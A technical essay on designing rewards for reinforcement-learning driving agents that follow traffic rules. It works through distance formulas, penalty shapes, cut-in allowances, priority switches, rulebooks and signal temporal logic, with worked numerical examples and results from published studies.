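The formula compares only where the two vehicles stop. That is enough if the vehicle ahead can brake harder than the ego vehicle, a condition that Lin and colleagues state. If the ego vehicle can brake harder, the two can collide while both are still moving.

The formula can underestimate the gap needed when the car behind can brake harder than the vehicle ahead. If a car that can brake at 8 m/s² follows a loaded lorry that can brake at only 4 m/s², both at 30 m/s, and the reaction time is 1 second, the formula gives 30 + 56.25 − 112.5 = −26.25 m, which implies that no gap is needed. The car actually needs at least 4 m because the lorry starts slowing first. By the time the car has matched the lorry's speed, two seconds after the lorry began to brake, the car has travelled 56 m and the lorry 52 m. A more reliable program calculates both positions throughout the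 manoeuvre and uses the largest reduction in the gap as the minimum distance.

A negative result can also be correct, for instance when the vehicle ahead is much faster. The program should then use zero, or preferably a minimum of a few metres, since the formula also gives a distance close to zero for cars crawling in a jam.

Neither this formula nor the half-the-speedometer rule leaves enough room if the vehicle ahead hits something and stops instantly. The ego vehicle would then need its full stopping distance, which is 105 m in the example at 30 m/s. For a speed of 100 km/h, BGN gives a stopping distance of 80 m in an emergency and 130 m with normal braking, while the half-the-speedometer rule gives a following distance of 50 m.

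### The shape of the penalty

Once the designer has a required distance, they must choose how much reward to subtract when the gap is shorter. The shape of this penalty affects how close the agent drives to the required distance and what it does when the gap is too short.

An agent that closes the gap to the car ahead gains reward once, but is penalised for the shorter gap at every later step. If it drives 1 m/s faster than the car ahead for one second, the gap shrinks by a metre and the agent earns an extra 0.04 at highway-env's rate. With a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty that continues indefinitely adds up to ten times the penalty for a single step.

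#### A flat penalty

A flat penalty subtracts the same amount from the reward at every step in which the gap is too short. Suppose the amount is 0.1, so that the penalties for staying in breach total 1.0. An agent that starts at the safe distance of 48.75 m and closes 40 m at 5 m/s earns an extra 0.2 in each of eight steps, or 1.14 after discounting. This is more than the total penalty, so the agent gains by breaking the rule. Once it is in breach, only the risk of a crash gives it a reason to stop closing the gap before it is 9 m from the car ahead. With a penalty of 0.2 per step, the total rises to 2.0, and the agent keeps a safe distance.

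A flat penalty also gives an agent little incentive to end a breach. At a gap of 20 m, the agent has to drop back almost 29 m before the penalty stops. If it drops back at 2 m/s, this takes more than 14 steps, during which it gives up speed and still receives the full penalty. The first penalty it avoids is so far ahead that it is discounted to less than a quarter of its full value.

#### A penalty that grows with the shortfall

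With a penalty proportional to the shortfall, the agent's reward increases with every metre it restores. If the penalty rises linearly from 0 at the safe distance to w at a gap of zero, each metre of shortfall adds w / 48.75 to the penalty per step, or about 0.2w in total. At highway-env's rate, closing up by a metre adds 0.04 to the reward. The agent therefore stays at the safe distance if w is above about 0.2, and keeps closing up if w is lower.

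Nageshrao and colleagues used a curve instead of a straight line. Their distance term, for a gap d shorter than the safe distance d_safe, is

r = exp(−(d − d_safe)² / (10 · d_safe)) − 1

and it is zero for longer gaps. In their example the safe distance is 40 m at a desired speed of 30 m/s, which gives these values:

| Gap | Reward |
|---|---|
| 40 m or more | 0 |
| 35 m | −0.06 |
| 30 m | −0.22 |
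| 20 m | −0.63 |
| 10 m | −0.89 |
| 5 m | −0.95 |

The curve is flat at the threshold, so the first metre of shortfall barely changes the reward. An agent that gains any reward by driving closer will therefore settle slightly inside the safe distance. If this term had a weight of 0.2 alongside highway-env's speed reward, the agent would settle at about 36 m. A designer who wants an actual gap of 40 m has to set d_safe somewhat above 40 m.

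The curve is steepest at a gap of about 26 m and flatter at shorter and longer gaps. Dropping back from 20 m to 30 m improves the reward by 0.41 per step, but going from 5 m to 10 m improves it by only 0.06. At very short distances, where a few extra metres matter most, the agent therefore has to learn mainly from the collision penalty.

The agent in this experiment drove on a simulated three-lane motorway with up to 30 other cars and made one decision per second. Its reward weighted distance, speed and lane position equally. Each term was at best zero, and the trained agent averaged about −0.025 per decision. That is a good score, but it does not show how well the agent kept its distance. If the speed and lane-position terms were zero throughout, an agent that always followed at 37 m would score about the same as one that followed at 20 m for 4% of the time.

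The distance term did not produce a usable driver by itself. Nageshrao and colleagues also gave the agent a safety check that replaced dangerous actions, and without this check, training always ended in collisions.

#### A signed reward

Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, used the distance rule's robustness as a reward. Robustness is a signed number that measures how much the vehicle satisfies or violates the rule. For a distance rule, the simplest version is the actual gap minus the safe distance. It distinguishes small violations from large ones, but it keeps rising after the gap exceeds the safe distance. Unless the designer caps it at zero, the agent can increase its reward by dropping further back.

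Huang and colleagues trained a network to estimate future reward from recorded scenes on German motorways, and a conventional planner used these estimates to choose a path. Compared with the immediate robustness at each position on the road, the network's estimates were low over larger areas behind other vehicles, including positions to the side where a lane change could lead to a violation. A distance reward can therefore teach a system to avoid both violations and the situations that lead to them. However, their evidence is a set of maps of these values, and they do not report how many violations were avoided.

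### Time to collision

Designers can also base the penalty on the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the speed at which it is shrinking. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* describes two such penalties that apply only when the time to collision is below a chosen threshold. One is constant, and the other grows as the time to collision falls. The review describes this measure as a better sign of danger than headway, because a short time to collision always calls for an immediate response, while a short headway may not.

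Like Pal and colleagues' definition of a safe distance, a penalty based on time to collision permits any gap at equal speeds, because the time to collision is then infinite. An agent 10 m behind another car at 30 m/s incurs no penalty, although its headway is a third of a second. If the car ahead then brakes at 8 m/s² and the agent reacts after a second and brakes at 6 m/s², they collide about 1.7 seconds after the car ahead starts braking. The penalty starts only once the gap is shrinking, which is too late to avoid the crash.

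An agent trained on this penalty alone can learn to creep up on the car ahead. With a threshold of 3 seconds and a closing speed of 1 m/s, it can close the gap to 3 m before it loses any reward.

The safety check that Nageshrao and colleagues used avoids this by adding a fixed distance. It requires

gap > 3 s × closing speed + 15 m

To prevent crashes, the agent must keep at least 15 m from the vehicle ahead when their speeds are equal, and at least 39 m when it closes on a lorry at 8 m/s. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), 15 m is a headway of half a second. It is also well below 27 m, the distance in metres equal to a quarter of the speed in km/h, below which German fines rise sharply.

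The two kinds of term work well together. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (2019), Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues kept the exponential distance term and added a large negative reward for any action that failed the check. They also trained a second network to predict the traffic several steps ahead and gave the agent a large negative reward if a predicted state failed the check. In 3,000 test runs, the agent with the prediction network had significantly fewer collisions than the agent with the check alone. In a design like this, the agent learns an ordinary following distance from the smooth term, and the large penalty marks the distance at which a crash becomes likely.

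### Cut-ins

All of these penalties assume that the agent controls the gap. On a motorway, another driver can pull into the gap and immediately put the agent in breach of the rule. This is especially likely when the agent keeps the legal distance, because that leaves room for another car.

German courts find a driver at fault only if the gap was more than temporarily too short, according to Haufe's *Sicherheitsabstand*, a legal publisher's commentary. A driver is not immediately at fault when the gap shrinks because the driver ahead brakes suddenly or changes lane. How long the gap must remain too short is disputed. One higher regional court, in Hamm, required at least 3 seconds or 140 m of driving.

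The formal distance rule that Huang and colleagues took from Maierhofer and colleagues similarly gives the ego vehicle a set time, t_c, to restore the safe distance after another vehicle begins to cut in. The rule applies to a vehicle ahead in the same lane only if that vehicle did not begin to cut in within the last t_c seconds.

#### What the agent learns without the allowance

Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s when another car, also at 30 m/s, pulls in 22 m ahead. The safe distance is 48.75 m, so the agent starts to incur penalties. It can respond in two ways:

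- It brakes at 6 m/s². After one second its speed is 24 m/s and the gap is 25 m. Because it is now slower than the car ahead, the safe distance has fallen to 15.75 m, and the breach is over.
- It slows gently, at 1 m/s². The breach lasts about 3.6 seconds.

If the simulator checks once per second, starting at the cut-in, the agent receives one penalty for braking hard and four for slowing gently. It therefore learns to brake hard whenever someone pulls in, which endangers the traffic behind. Braking this way may also be illegal, since § 4(1) forbids drivers from braking hard without a compelling reason when others are behind them. Lin and colleagues describe a similar conflict in a German town, where a car approaching traffic lights at 7.7 m/s could not restore its safe distance without breaking the rule against abrupt braking. Their system had to use an emergency plan that stopped the car.

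The agent may also learn to tailgate so that other cars can't pull in. Suppose the exponential term uses a safe distance of 40 m, a car cuts in every 20 seconds, and each cut-in brings a total penalty of 3, or an average of 0.15 per step. The penalty for following at 35 m is only 0.06 per step, so the agent increases its total reward if the shorter gap prevents more than 40% of the cut-ins. A flat penalty is the same for a slightly short gap as for a very short one, so it gives the agent much less incentive to shorten the gap slightly to prevent cut-ins.

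An allowance removes the penalty for the cut-in, which gave the agent most of its incentive to tailgate. Some incentive remains because the agent still loses speed each time it drops back.

#### Setting the allowance

The time t_c has to suit the distance test. In the example, an agent that slows at 1 m/s² needs 3.6 seconds to meet the braking-based distance, but 6.4 seconds to meet half the speedometer. A t_c of 4 seconds would be enough for the first test, but would still push the agent to brake harder under the second.

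The simulator must also record which vehicle changed lanes. If it starts the allowance whenever a new vehicle appears in front, the agent can move into a short gap and drive there without penalty until the time runs out. It can then change lanes again and start a new allowance. The formal rule avoids this because only a cut-in by the other vehicle starts the allowance. The agent's state should also include the time left in the allowance.

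A deadline can also postpone hard braking instead of preventing it. With an allowance of 4 seconds, an agent that earns reward for speed can wait 3 seconds and then brake hard for 1. The designer could phase in the penalty over the allowance, so that waiting reduces the reward, or add a separate penalty for hard braking. According to the review of reward functions, a penalty for hard braking can conflict with safety, so it should not apply when the agent has to brake hard to avoid a crash.

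#### When the car ahead brakes

A braking-based test can also penalise an agent that has kept exactly the right distance. Suppose the agent is 48.75 m behind another car, both are travelling at 30 m/s, and the car ahead brakes at 8 m/s². One second later, the car ahead has slowed to 22 m/s and the gap is 44.75 m. The formula now requires 74.75 m because it includes another full second of reaction time. The agent is 30 m short of that, but it can still avoid a crash by immediately braking at 6 m/s², which requires a gap of exactly 44.75 m.

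The safe distance is meant to shrink when the driver ahead brakes suddenly. German courts excuse the shorter gap that results, but the formal rule makes an exception only when another vehicle cuts in. A designer who uses the rule as a reward should extend the exception to sudden braking, or the agent will learn to keep a longer gap than § 4(1) requires.

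## Combining rule terms with the collision penalty and the wish to make progress

A learning agent receives a single reward at each step, so the designer has to combine the lane and distance terms with a penalty for crashing and a reward for making progress. If the reward contained only penalties for breaking rules, an agent could avoid them all by stopping in the right-hand lane. If the reward for speed were too large, the agent would break any rule that slowed it down.

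### A switch between three categories

Wolf and colleagues sort their reward terms into three categories and rank them: collisions, then traffic rules, then driving style. At each step, the agent receives only the reward for the highest-ranked category that applies:

- R = R_collision if the ego vehicle has crashed
- R = R_rules if it has not crashed but is breaking a rule
- R = R_style otherwise

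This is a priority switch. Its three parts are

R_collision = θ_t · r_collision

R_rules = r_passRight + r_notEnter + r_safeDistance + r_keepRight

R_style = r_action + r_velocity

The four rule terms correspond to the motorway rules already described, and r_notEnter represents the ban on moving into the acceleration lane. Under driving style, r_action discourages unnecessary changes of lane or speed, and r_velocity encourages the agent to keep to a desired speed. A crash ends the episode, so the agent receives no further reward. Trying to change into a lane that does not exist also counts as a crash.

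The paper gives no numerical values for any of these terms. It also doesn't specify whether r_velocity is a bonus for driving at the desired speed or a penalty for missing it, and the difference matters a great deal.

The switch prevents a reward for good driving in one respect from offsetting the penalty for a violation in another. Suppose the agent earns 1 for driving at the desired speed and loses 0.5 for following too closely. An agent that tailgates at the desired speed receives 0.5 if the designer adds the two terms, but −0.5 with the switch. Wolf and colleagues argue that the switch also makes learning easier, because lower-ranked rewards no longer obscure the penalty.

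The switch adds the terms for the four rules without ranking them, so the agent can break one rule to satisfy another. For example, if the keep-right penalty is larger than the distance penalty, the agent earns more reward by moving right into a gap that is too short.

The symbol θ stands for adjustable parameters, which the researchers use to change the desired speed without retraining. For each training episode, they draw a desired speed at random, from 80 to 115 km/h on the motorway and from 40 to 80 km/h in the merging scenario. The same scene can therefore earn different rewards in different episodes, but the network can distinguish these cases because the state includes the difference between the desired and actual speed. After training, a user can enter a new desired speed, and the agent drives faster or slower.

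### How large the collision penalty has to be

Suppose that breaking a rule costs 1 per step and that the agent never manages to end the breach. With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is ten times the cost of one step, as for a permanent distance penalty:

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

A crash ends the episode, and the rule penalties end with it. If the agent would otherwise receive another 10 in rule penalties, a collision penalty of only 8 leaves it better off by 2 if it crashes. The collision penalty therefore has to be more than 10 to make crashing worse than continuing.

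Even a temporary breach can have this effect. With a collision penalty of 8, sixteen steps of rule-breaking already bring a larger total penalty than the crash. The agent can also break several rules at once, for example by driving in the middle lane of a motorway without an excuse, too close to the car ahead and faster than a car to its left. If each of these three breaches carries a penalty of 1 per step, the collision penalty has to exceed 30. With a discount factor of 0.99, future penalties count for more, and the threshold that the collision penalty has to exceed for a single rule rises from 10 to 100.

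In Wolf and colleagues' set-up, the agent can always escape quickly by ending the episode. From the right-hand lane, this takes one action, trying to change lanes to the right.

*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar problem, previously pointed out by Knox and colleagues, with penalties for lack of progress. If an obstacle blocks the road, an agent may drive into it because the penalties for waiting add up to more than the penalty for crashing.

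The problem disappears if the agent earns positive rewards for as long as it drives, because an agent that crashes then loses all its future rewards and also receives the penalty. The standard reward in highway-env works this way, since the simulator rescales it to lie between 0 and 1.

### Trading a rule for speed over time

The priority switch ranks goals within a step, but the agent maximises its return over many steps, so it can still gain by breaking a rule now to drive faster later.

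Suppose a slow car stays in the left lane of a two-lane carriageway. The ego vehicle is behind it, in the empty right-hand lane, and may not go past. Being stuck costs 0.2 per step. Passing on the right costs 0.5 per step for four steps, after which the ego vehicle drives at its desired speed and loses nothing. The returns are:

- Staying behind: −0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = −2.00
- Passing: −0.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = −1.72

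The agent passes, although the rule penalty is larger than the speed penalty in every step. It would also pass if it expected to be stuck for only 19 steps. To prevent this, the designer would have to raise the rule penalty above 0.58 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the rule penalty would have to be above 5, because the discounted sum of speed penalties for being stuck grows tenfold while the pass still takes only four steps.

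Now suppose that speed is a bonus. The agent earns 1 per step at its desired speed and 0.8 when stuck, so the difference is still 0.2. The returns become:

- Staying behind: 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.00
- Passing: −1.72 + 0.9⁴ × 10 = 4.84

This time the agent obeys. While it is breaking the rule, the switch withholds the speed bonus, so each step of passing costs 1.5 compared with driving legally at the desired speed, instead of 0.5. If the designer simply added the terms, the agent would keep the bonus while passing and would break the rule:

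| How the designer combines speed and rules | Staying behind | Passing on the right | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed as a penalty, with a switch or a sum | −2.00 | −1.72 | Passes |
| Speed as a bonus, with a sum | 8.00 | 8.28 | Passes |
| Speed as a bonus, with a switch | 8.00 | 4.84 | Stays behind |

Speed penalties cause another problem under a switch. Because the rule penalty replaces the speed penalty instead of adding to it, an agent losing 0.2 per step gains from any breach with a penalty below 0.2. If the distance penalty grows from zero, for example, the agent can follow slightly inside the safe distance and lose only 0.01 per step. A designer who uses a switch should therefore make even the smallest rule penalty larger than the largest driving-style penalty, or reward speed with a bonus instead.

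### Sums and weights

Most designers do not use a switch. In most of the papers that *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* covers, the reward is a plain sum of the terms, which sets no priority among safety, rules, progress and comfort. Others multiply each term by a weight before adding:

R = w₁ · r_safety + w₂ · r_rules + w₃ · r_progress + w₄ · r_comfort

In principle, a designer can make the weights so unequal that they act as a ranking. Suppose the speed reward lies between 0 and 1 per step and the discount factor is 0.9. The agent can then gain at most 10 from speed, so a penalty above 10 for a single step of rule-breaking outweighs any possible gain. The discounted penalties for a permanent breach then add up to more than 100, and the collision penalty has to be higher still.

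Weights like these create new problems. If an agent loses more reward from one second of following too closely than it could ever earn by driving, it will not merge into dense traffic when it expects to be briefly too close to another vehicle. The network also has to estimate values in the hundreds, where a 1% error is as large as the whole speed reward for a step.

With more moderate weights, the designer must again decide how heavily to penalise each rule violation. According to the review, there are no intuitive guidelines for choosing these weights by hand, and the best ones may change with the situation or the manoeuvre. Researchers can also estimate weights from recordings of expert drivers, but this takes a lot of computing power and varied data. The review also notes that switches work in simple scenarios but depend on expert knowledge and need more conditions as the traffic becomes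 more realistic.

### Ranking long-run values

The switch fails over time because it ranks the rewards of single steps. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, rank long-run values instead. Their agent uses a lexicographic order, in which a lower-ranked goal matters only when the higher-ranked goals leave more than one action open.

The agent has four goals, in this order:

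1. Lane changes. A hand-written rule excludes impossible ones, such as a change to the left where there is no left lane.
2. Safety. The agent loses 1 for a collision, or if the time to collision with any vehicle is below 3 seconds and still falling.
3. Traffic rules. It loses 1 for failing to give way, 0.02 for failing to proceed when it has right of way, and up to 1 for being in the wrong lane for its turn.
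4. Comfort and speed. A hand-written rule prefers to accelerate up to the speed limit without extreme manoeuvres.

The agent learns separate Q-values for safety and for traffic rules. To choose among its nine actions, it first removes impossible lane changes. It then keeps only the actions whose safety value is within a tolerance of the best one, and from those it keeps the actions whose rule value is within a tolerance of the best one. Finally, it uses the comfort and speed rule to choose among the remaining actions. During training, the tolerance was 0.2 for both learned goals.

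In the example of the slow car, moving alongside it on the right would lower the rule value by at least 0.5. This is more than the tolerance, so the agent rejects the action regardless of how much time it would save.

The size of the tolerance still matters. If the penalty for passing on the right were only 0.1 per step, each step would be within the tolerance, and the agent could complete the whole pass. At a discount factor of 0.9, a tolerance of 0.2 per step can add up to a loss of 2 over time.

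Li and Czarnecki tested the method in SUMO, at a junction where a minor road crosses a major one. They compared it with a DQN that received a weighted sum of the same rewards, and evaluated each agent in 1,000 random episodes:

| Agent | Collisions | Failures to give way | Turns from the wrong lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Lexicographic order | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
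| Lexicographic order, with a separate collision estimate for each nearby vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

They tried other weights for the sum, but the results were not significantly better. They noted that a good set might exist, but that testing each set required training a new agent. The comparison somewhat favors the lexicographic ordering, because the agents that used it had hand-written rules for two of the four goals, while the weighted-sum agent had to learn everything.

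The review recommends rulebooks instead of this approach, because a strict order cannot treat two goals as equally important and the designer still has to tune a tolerance for each goal.

### Rulebooks

A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority among them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed the idea in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019) for the self-driving cars of nuTonomy, then owned by the car-parts supplier Aptiv.

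Each rule is a function that takes a complete outcome, including the paths of all other road users, and returns a number for how badly the outcome violates the rule. Zero means full compliance. For a speed limit, the number could be the time spent above the limit. If the function only returned whether the rule was broken, a car that had to exceed the limit would have no reason to slow down again.

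Under the rulebook, outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y, there is a higher-ranked rule that y violates more than x. If the designer ranks all the rules in a single order, the comparison is lexicographic, but the designer may also leave two rules unranked relative to each other.

Censi and colleagues give the example of a car with an obstacle in its lane. It can stop behind the obstacle, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary on a shorter or a longer path. The most important rule is not to remain blocked, and the least important is to keep the path short. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of obstacles rank between these two, but the designer has not ranked them against each other. All three ways past the obstacle are then better than stopping, and the shorter path across the boundary is better than the longer one.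 The rulebook does not determine whether squeezing past is better than crossing the boundary. The car squeezes past if the designer later ranks lane-keeping above clearance, and crosses the boundary if the ranking is reversed.

This lets developers write a rulebook in stages. Censi and colleagues suggest a base rulebook for all countries, to which developers add local rules and priorities. For a German motorway, a designer could start with collisions and the minimum distance, then add, with lower priority, the ban on overtaking on the right and the duty to keep right.

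#### From a rulebook to a learning agent

nuTonomy's cars used rulebooks to choose among planned paths. A reinforcement-learning agent needs a reward at every step, and researchers have found two ways of providing it.

One way to combine the terms is to convert their ranking into weights. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) scales every term to between 0 and 1, arranges the terms in levels and derives a weight from each level. Unlike the usual rulebook, it does not rank progress last, because an agent with too little reward for progress has no reason to set off. The result is still a weighted sum, so the agent can sacrifice a higher-ranked goal if it gains enough on a lower-ranked one.

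The other way is to build the ranking into the learning algorithm. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, trained an agent in CARLA to cross junctions without traffic lights. Its goals, from highest to lowest, were safety, low risk, lane-keeping, progress and comfort. The network estimates a separate range of possible returns for each goal. The agent works down the ranking and discards the actions that are clearly worse for each goal. A discarded action stays excluded even if it is better for a lower-ranked goal. The algorithm applies the same filter when it updates its estimates during training.

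In the densest traffic, this agent completed 63.7% of its routes and collided in 35.3%. An agent with the same type of network but a weighted sum instead of a ranking completed 43.4% and collided in 53.8%. The difference was smaller in light traffic, where the agents completed 81.6% and 73.7% of their routes. Neither agent was close to safe, but the ranking clearly helped.

The ranking still needed a tolerance, however. Abouelazm and colleagues explain that a strict order can make an agent give up a lot of progress for a negligible gain in clearance, and even never move, so they ignore small differences between actions. An early version with a tolerance of 0.4 completed only 45.5% of its routes in dense traffic, barely more than the weighted sum. Most of the improvement came from lowering the tolerance to 0.2. The review had recommended rulebooks partly because they need no thresholds, but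 that advantage seems to disappear when the agent has to learn uncertain values.

### Multiplying progress by penalty factors

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, reward only progress, and make progress worth less while the agent is breaking a rule. Their reward at each step is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the agent completed in that step. Each factor p is 1 if the agent complies with the corresponding rule and lower if it does not. T is a penalty that applies only when the episode ends.

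The factors in CARLA include:

- Speeding: falls from 1 to 0 as the excess over the limit rises from 0 to 8 km/h.
- Position in the lane: falls from 1 at the centre to 0 at the lane marking.
- Wrong side of the road or pavement: 0.
- Time to collision: 0.5 if the agent would hit something within a second at constant speed.

Serious violations end the episode, including collisions, running a red light or a stop sign, leaving the road, and standing still for more than 90 seconds. The penalty T is 1 for collisions and red lights and 0 for the rest. That is small compared with the 100 points available for a complete route, but the agent also misses out on the points it had not yet earned. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small so that an agent that still drives badly early in training does not learn to stay parked.

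Multiplication works well for a violation that brings an immediate gain. Driving at 54 km/h where the limit is 50 increases progress by 8%, but the speeding factor halves the reward for that progress. A violation whose gain comes later is harder to deter. Suppose the agent from the earlier example makes progress of 1 per step at its desired speed and 0.8 behind the slow car. With a factor of 0.5 during the four steps of passing on the right, staying behind yields 8.00 and passing yields 8.28, so the agent passes. The factor would have to be below about 0.42 to prevent this.

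The designer can also make the factor last longer than the violation. In CARLA, the factors for time to collision and discomfort stay in force for 500 simulator steps. If the factor of 0.5 for passing on the right did the same, passing would yield only 5.00.

A factor that multiplies the progress reward has no effect when the car is standing still, because its progress is already zero. An agent that stops much too close to the car ahead therefore loses no reward at the time.

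#### Results and the case for adding

Jaeger and colleagues compared their reward with that of Roach, an earlier CARLA agent, which adds up terms for speed, position and direction. Roach earned the full reward for speed while standing at a red light, so it sometimes learned to wait through the green phase for the next red light.

The comparison also depended on how many recorded steps the researchers used for each update of the network. They measured driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for each infraction. With 256 steps per update, the agent trained on Roach's reward scored 34 and the one trained on the simple reward scored 21. With 1,024 steps, the simple reward's score rose to 38, while Roach's fell to 2 because its agent had learned not to drive on many routes. Larger updates also made it practical to train on far more data, and with 300 million steps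 the simple reward reached 64. A hand-written planner with extra information about the test scenes scored 73.

Multiplying the terms was not always better than summing them. On nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded traffic, Jaeger and colleagues trained a second version that summed the terms for progress, speed limit, time to collision and comfort. It scored 93.1 in traffic that reacted to the agent, against 90.6 for the original. The second version also had twice as much training data, and its weights matched those in the benchmark's own score. In early CARLA experiments, summing worked worse because a stationary car receives the full reward for every term except progress. In nuPlan, the recording starts with the car already moving, so the agent cannot avoid driving.

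nuPlan also exposed a weakness in using the end of an episode as a punishment. Its scenes last 15 seconds, and an agent that finishes its route early has no more progress to lose. The agents drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. Jaeger and colleagues solved this by reducing the normal reward to 40% and adding a bonus of 0.4 for every step the agent survived.

None of this tests the German motorway rules. The reward has no term for keeping right or for overtaking on the right, and the experiments covered urban driving at up to 80 km/h.

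### Random weights in self-play

A designer can train one policy on many sets of reward weights instead of looking for the right set before training. Gigaflow, the self-play system introduced in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), does this on a large scale. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* describes Gigaflow's agents as training with randomly varied reward weights, so the simulated roads contain many kinds of driver. According to *SHRED* (2026), a single policy controls cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and their behaviour differs mainly because the policy receives different conditioning variables.

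Giving the policy the weight of a rule as an input extends what Wolf and colleagues did with desired speed. The designer can then train once and compare strict and lenient settings, whereas Li and Czarnecki had to train a new agent for every set of weights. The agent also meets other drivers who obey the rules to different degrees, which should make it less dependent on everyone else driving as it does.

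*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* calls the approach highly effective but lists two drawbacks. Gigaflow trained for ten days and covered 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. The designer also has to choose the range the weights are drawn from, so much of the tuning shifts from the weights to their distribution.

Varying the weights does not help with a rule that the reward leaves out or measures badly. Sisask and colleagues followed Gigaflow's approach and confirmed that different weights produced the intended variety of driving styles. But their agents exploited a loophole in the reward for traffic lights and had no incentive to stop at stop signs.

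### Scoring each rule −1, 0 or +1

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) used rule scores to improve a model that could already drive. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and text as input and outputs control commands, in this case throttle and steering. They first trained theirs to imitate an automated driver in CARLA, using about 20,000 images. They then fine-tuned it with reinforcement learning on three parts of the British Highway Code: adapting speed to the conditions, keeping a safe distance, and giving way to pedestrians and cyclists.

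For each image, the model proposes four actions. A simple vehicle model predicts where each action would take the car, and a program checks the result against the rules. Each rule scores −1 if the action violates it, +1 if the action satisfies it, and 0 if it does not apply. The reward is

R = average score of the rules that apply + 0.05 × share of those rules satisfied − squared difference from the automated driver's action

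The algorithm then makes the actions that scored above the average of the four more likely.

This reward has no term for progress. The imitation term encourages progress instead, because the automated driver that the model imitates was driving to a destination. The reward also covers only one action and its immediate result, so the model cannot learn to break a rule now for a gain later.

Averaging the scores gives all the rules equal weight and makes a violation lower the reward by less when more rules apply. If only one rule applies, breaking it lowers the reward by 2.05. If all three apply, breaking one lowers it by 0.68. A pedestrian crossing in front of the car therefore gets less weight when the car is also following another vehicle than when the road is otherwise empty. A designer could avoid this by adding the scores instead of averaging them, or by ranking the rules.

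Dagda and colleagues compared three fine-tuning algorithms on about 3,600 new images. The best of them raised the share of rule checks that the model passed from 92.9% to 97.6%. The average scores show where the improvement came from:

| Rule | After imitation only | After fine-tuning with the best algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Safe distance | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Giving way to pedestrians and cyclists | −1.00 | 1.00 |

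After imitation alone, the model never slowed down when it had to give way, but after fine-tuning it always did. Its compliance with the speed rule on icy roads also rose, from 43.6% to 100%. Imitation could not have taught it this, because the automated driver it imitated did not always obey the rules. Compliance with the distance rule improved least, and Dagda and colleagues suggest that this is because the right gap keeps changing with the behaviour of other vehicles.

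They also retrained the model with one rule at a time left out of the reward. Violations of the give-way rule rose from 0% to 6.1% when that rule was left out, which they take as evidence that the model learns each rule from its own score. But these violations also rose to 5.4% without the speed rule and to 4.4% without the distance rule. All three rules often require the car to slow down, so the model may be learning from each score to brake more in general. The best version did brake more often when driving straight ahead, in 38.7% of cases, compared with about 30% for the other two versions.

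The tests used recorded images and the model never drove the car, so braking too often did not affect the traffic behind or the journey time.

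## Rules with exceptions, deadlines and memory

A simulator can check some traffic rules from a single snapshot, such as the rule that the ego vehicle must not drive faster than a car to its left. Other rules cover a stretch of time. For example, when another car pulls in too close, the driver behind has a few seconds to restore the gap, and an overtaking driver must be back in the right lane before a no-overtaking sign.

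### What a snapshot leaves out

Standard reinforcement-learning algorithms assume that the reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The deadline for restoring a gap does not fit this assumption. For example, two drivers might each be travelling at 30 m/s, 22 m behind a car going at the same speed. A car pulled in ahead of the first driver two seconds ago, while the second driver has been tailgating for a minute. Only the second has broken the rule, but a reward calculated from positions and speeds is the same for both. The agent learns to brake hard after every cut-in if the designer penalises both drivers, and to tailgate if the designer excuses both.

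The no-overtaking sign causes a different problem. The simulator needs no memory to check whether the car is in the right lane as it passes the sign, but by then it is too late to change lanes. A car alongside a lorry 100 m before the sign receives the same reward as it would without the sign, so a program that chooses actions by their immediate reward will carry on overtaking.

A learning agent can do better because it estimates the return, if its state includes the distance to the sign. With steps of 0.1 seconds and a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty three seconds ahead counts for 74% of its size. With a discount factor of 0.9, it counts for only 4%, and the agent effectively ignores the sign until the sign is very close. A designer who shortens the time step therefore has to raise the discount factor too.

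A designer can handle a single deadline by adding a timer to the state. With dozens of rules, separate bookkeeping for each one becomes hard to check, so researchers instead use two general tools, temporal logic and reward machines.

### Signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for conditions on quantities that change over time, such as a speed or a gap. Its simplest formulas are inequalities. A designer can join them with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and can add a time window:

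- □[a,b] means "at all times between a and b seconds from now".
- ◇[a,b] means "at some time between a and b seconds from now".

With an allowance of four seconds, the rule for cut-ins becomes

□ ( cut-in ⇒ ◇[0,4] gap > d_safe )

This reads as "At all times, if another vehicle cuts in, then at some time in the next four seconds the gap is greater than the safe distance."

#### Calculating robustness

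STL also gives a formula a robustness, the signed number that measures how far the driving satisfies or violates it. The calculation starts from the inequalities and works outwards:

- The robustness of "gap > d_safe" is the gap minus the safe distance.
- "Not" reverses the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger.
- "At all times" takes the smallest value in the window, and "at some time" takes the largest.

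In the earlier cut-in example, the gap to the car ahead changes over time. The ego vehicle is driving at 30 m/s when a car at the same speed pulls in 22 m ahead. The ego vehicle then slows at 1 m/s², which reduces the safe distance.

| Seconds after the cut-in | Gap | Safe distance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 m | 48.8 m | −26.8 m |
| 1 | 22.5 m | 42.8 m | −20.3 m |
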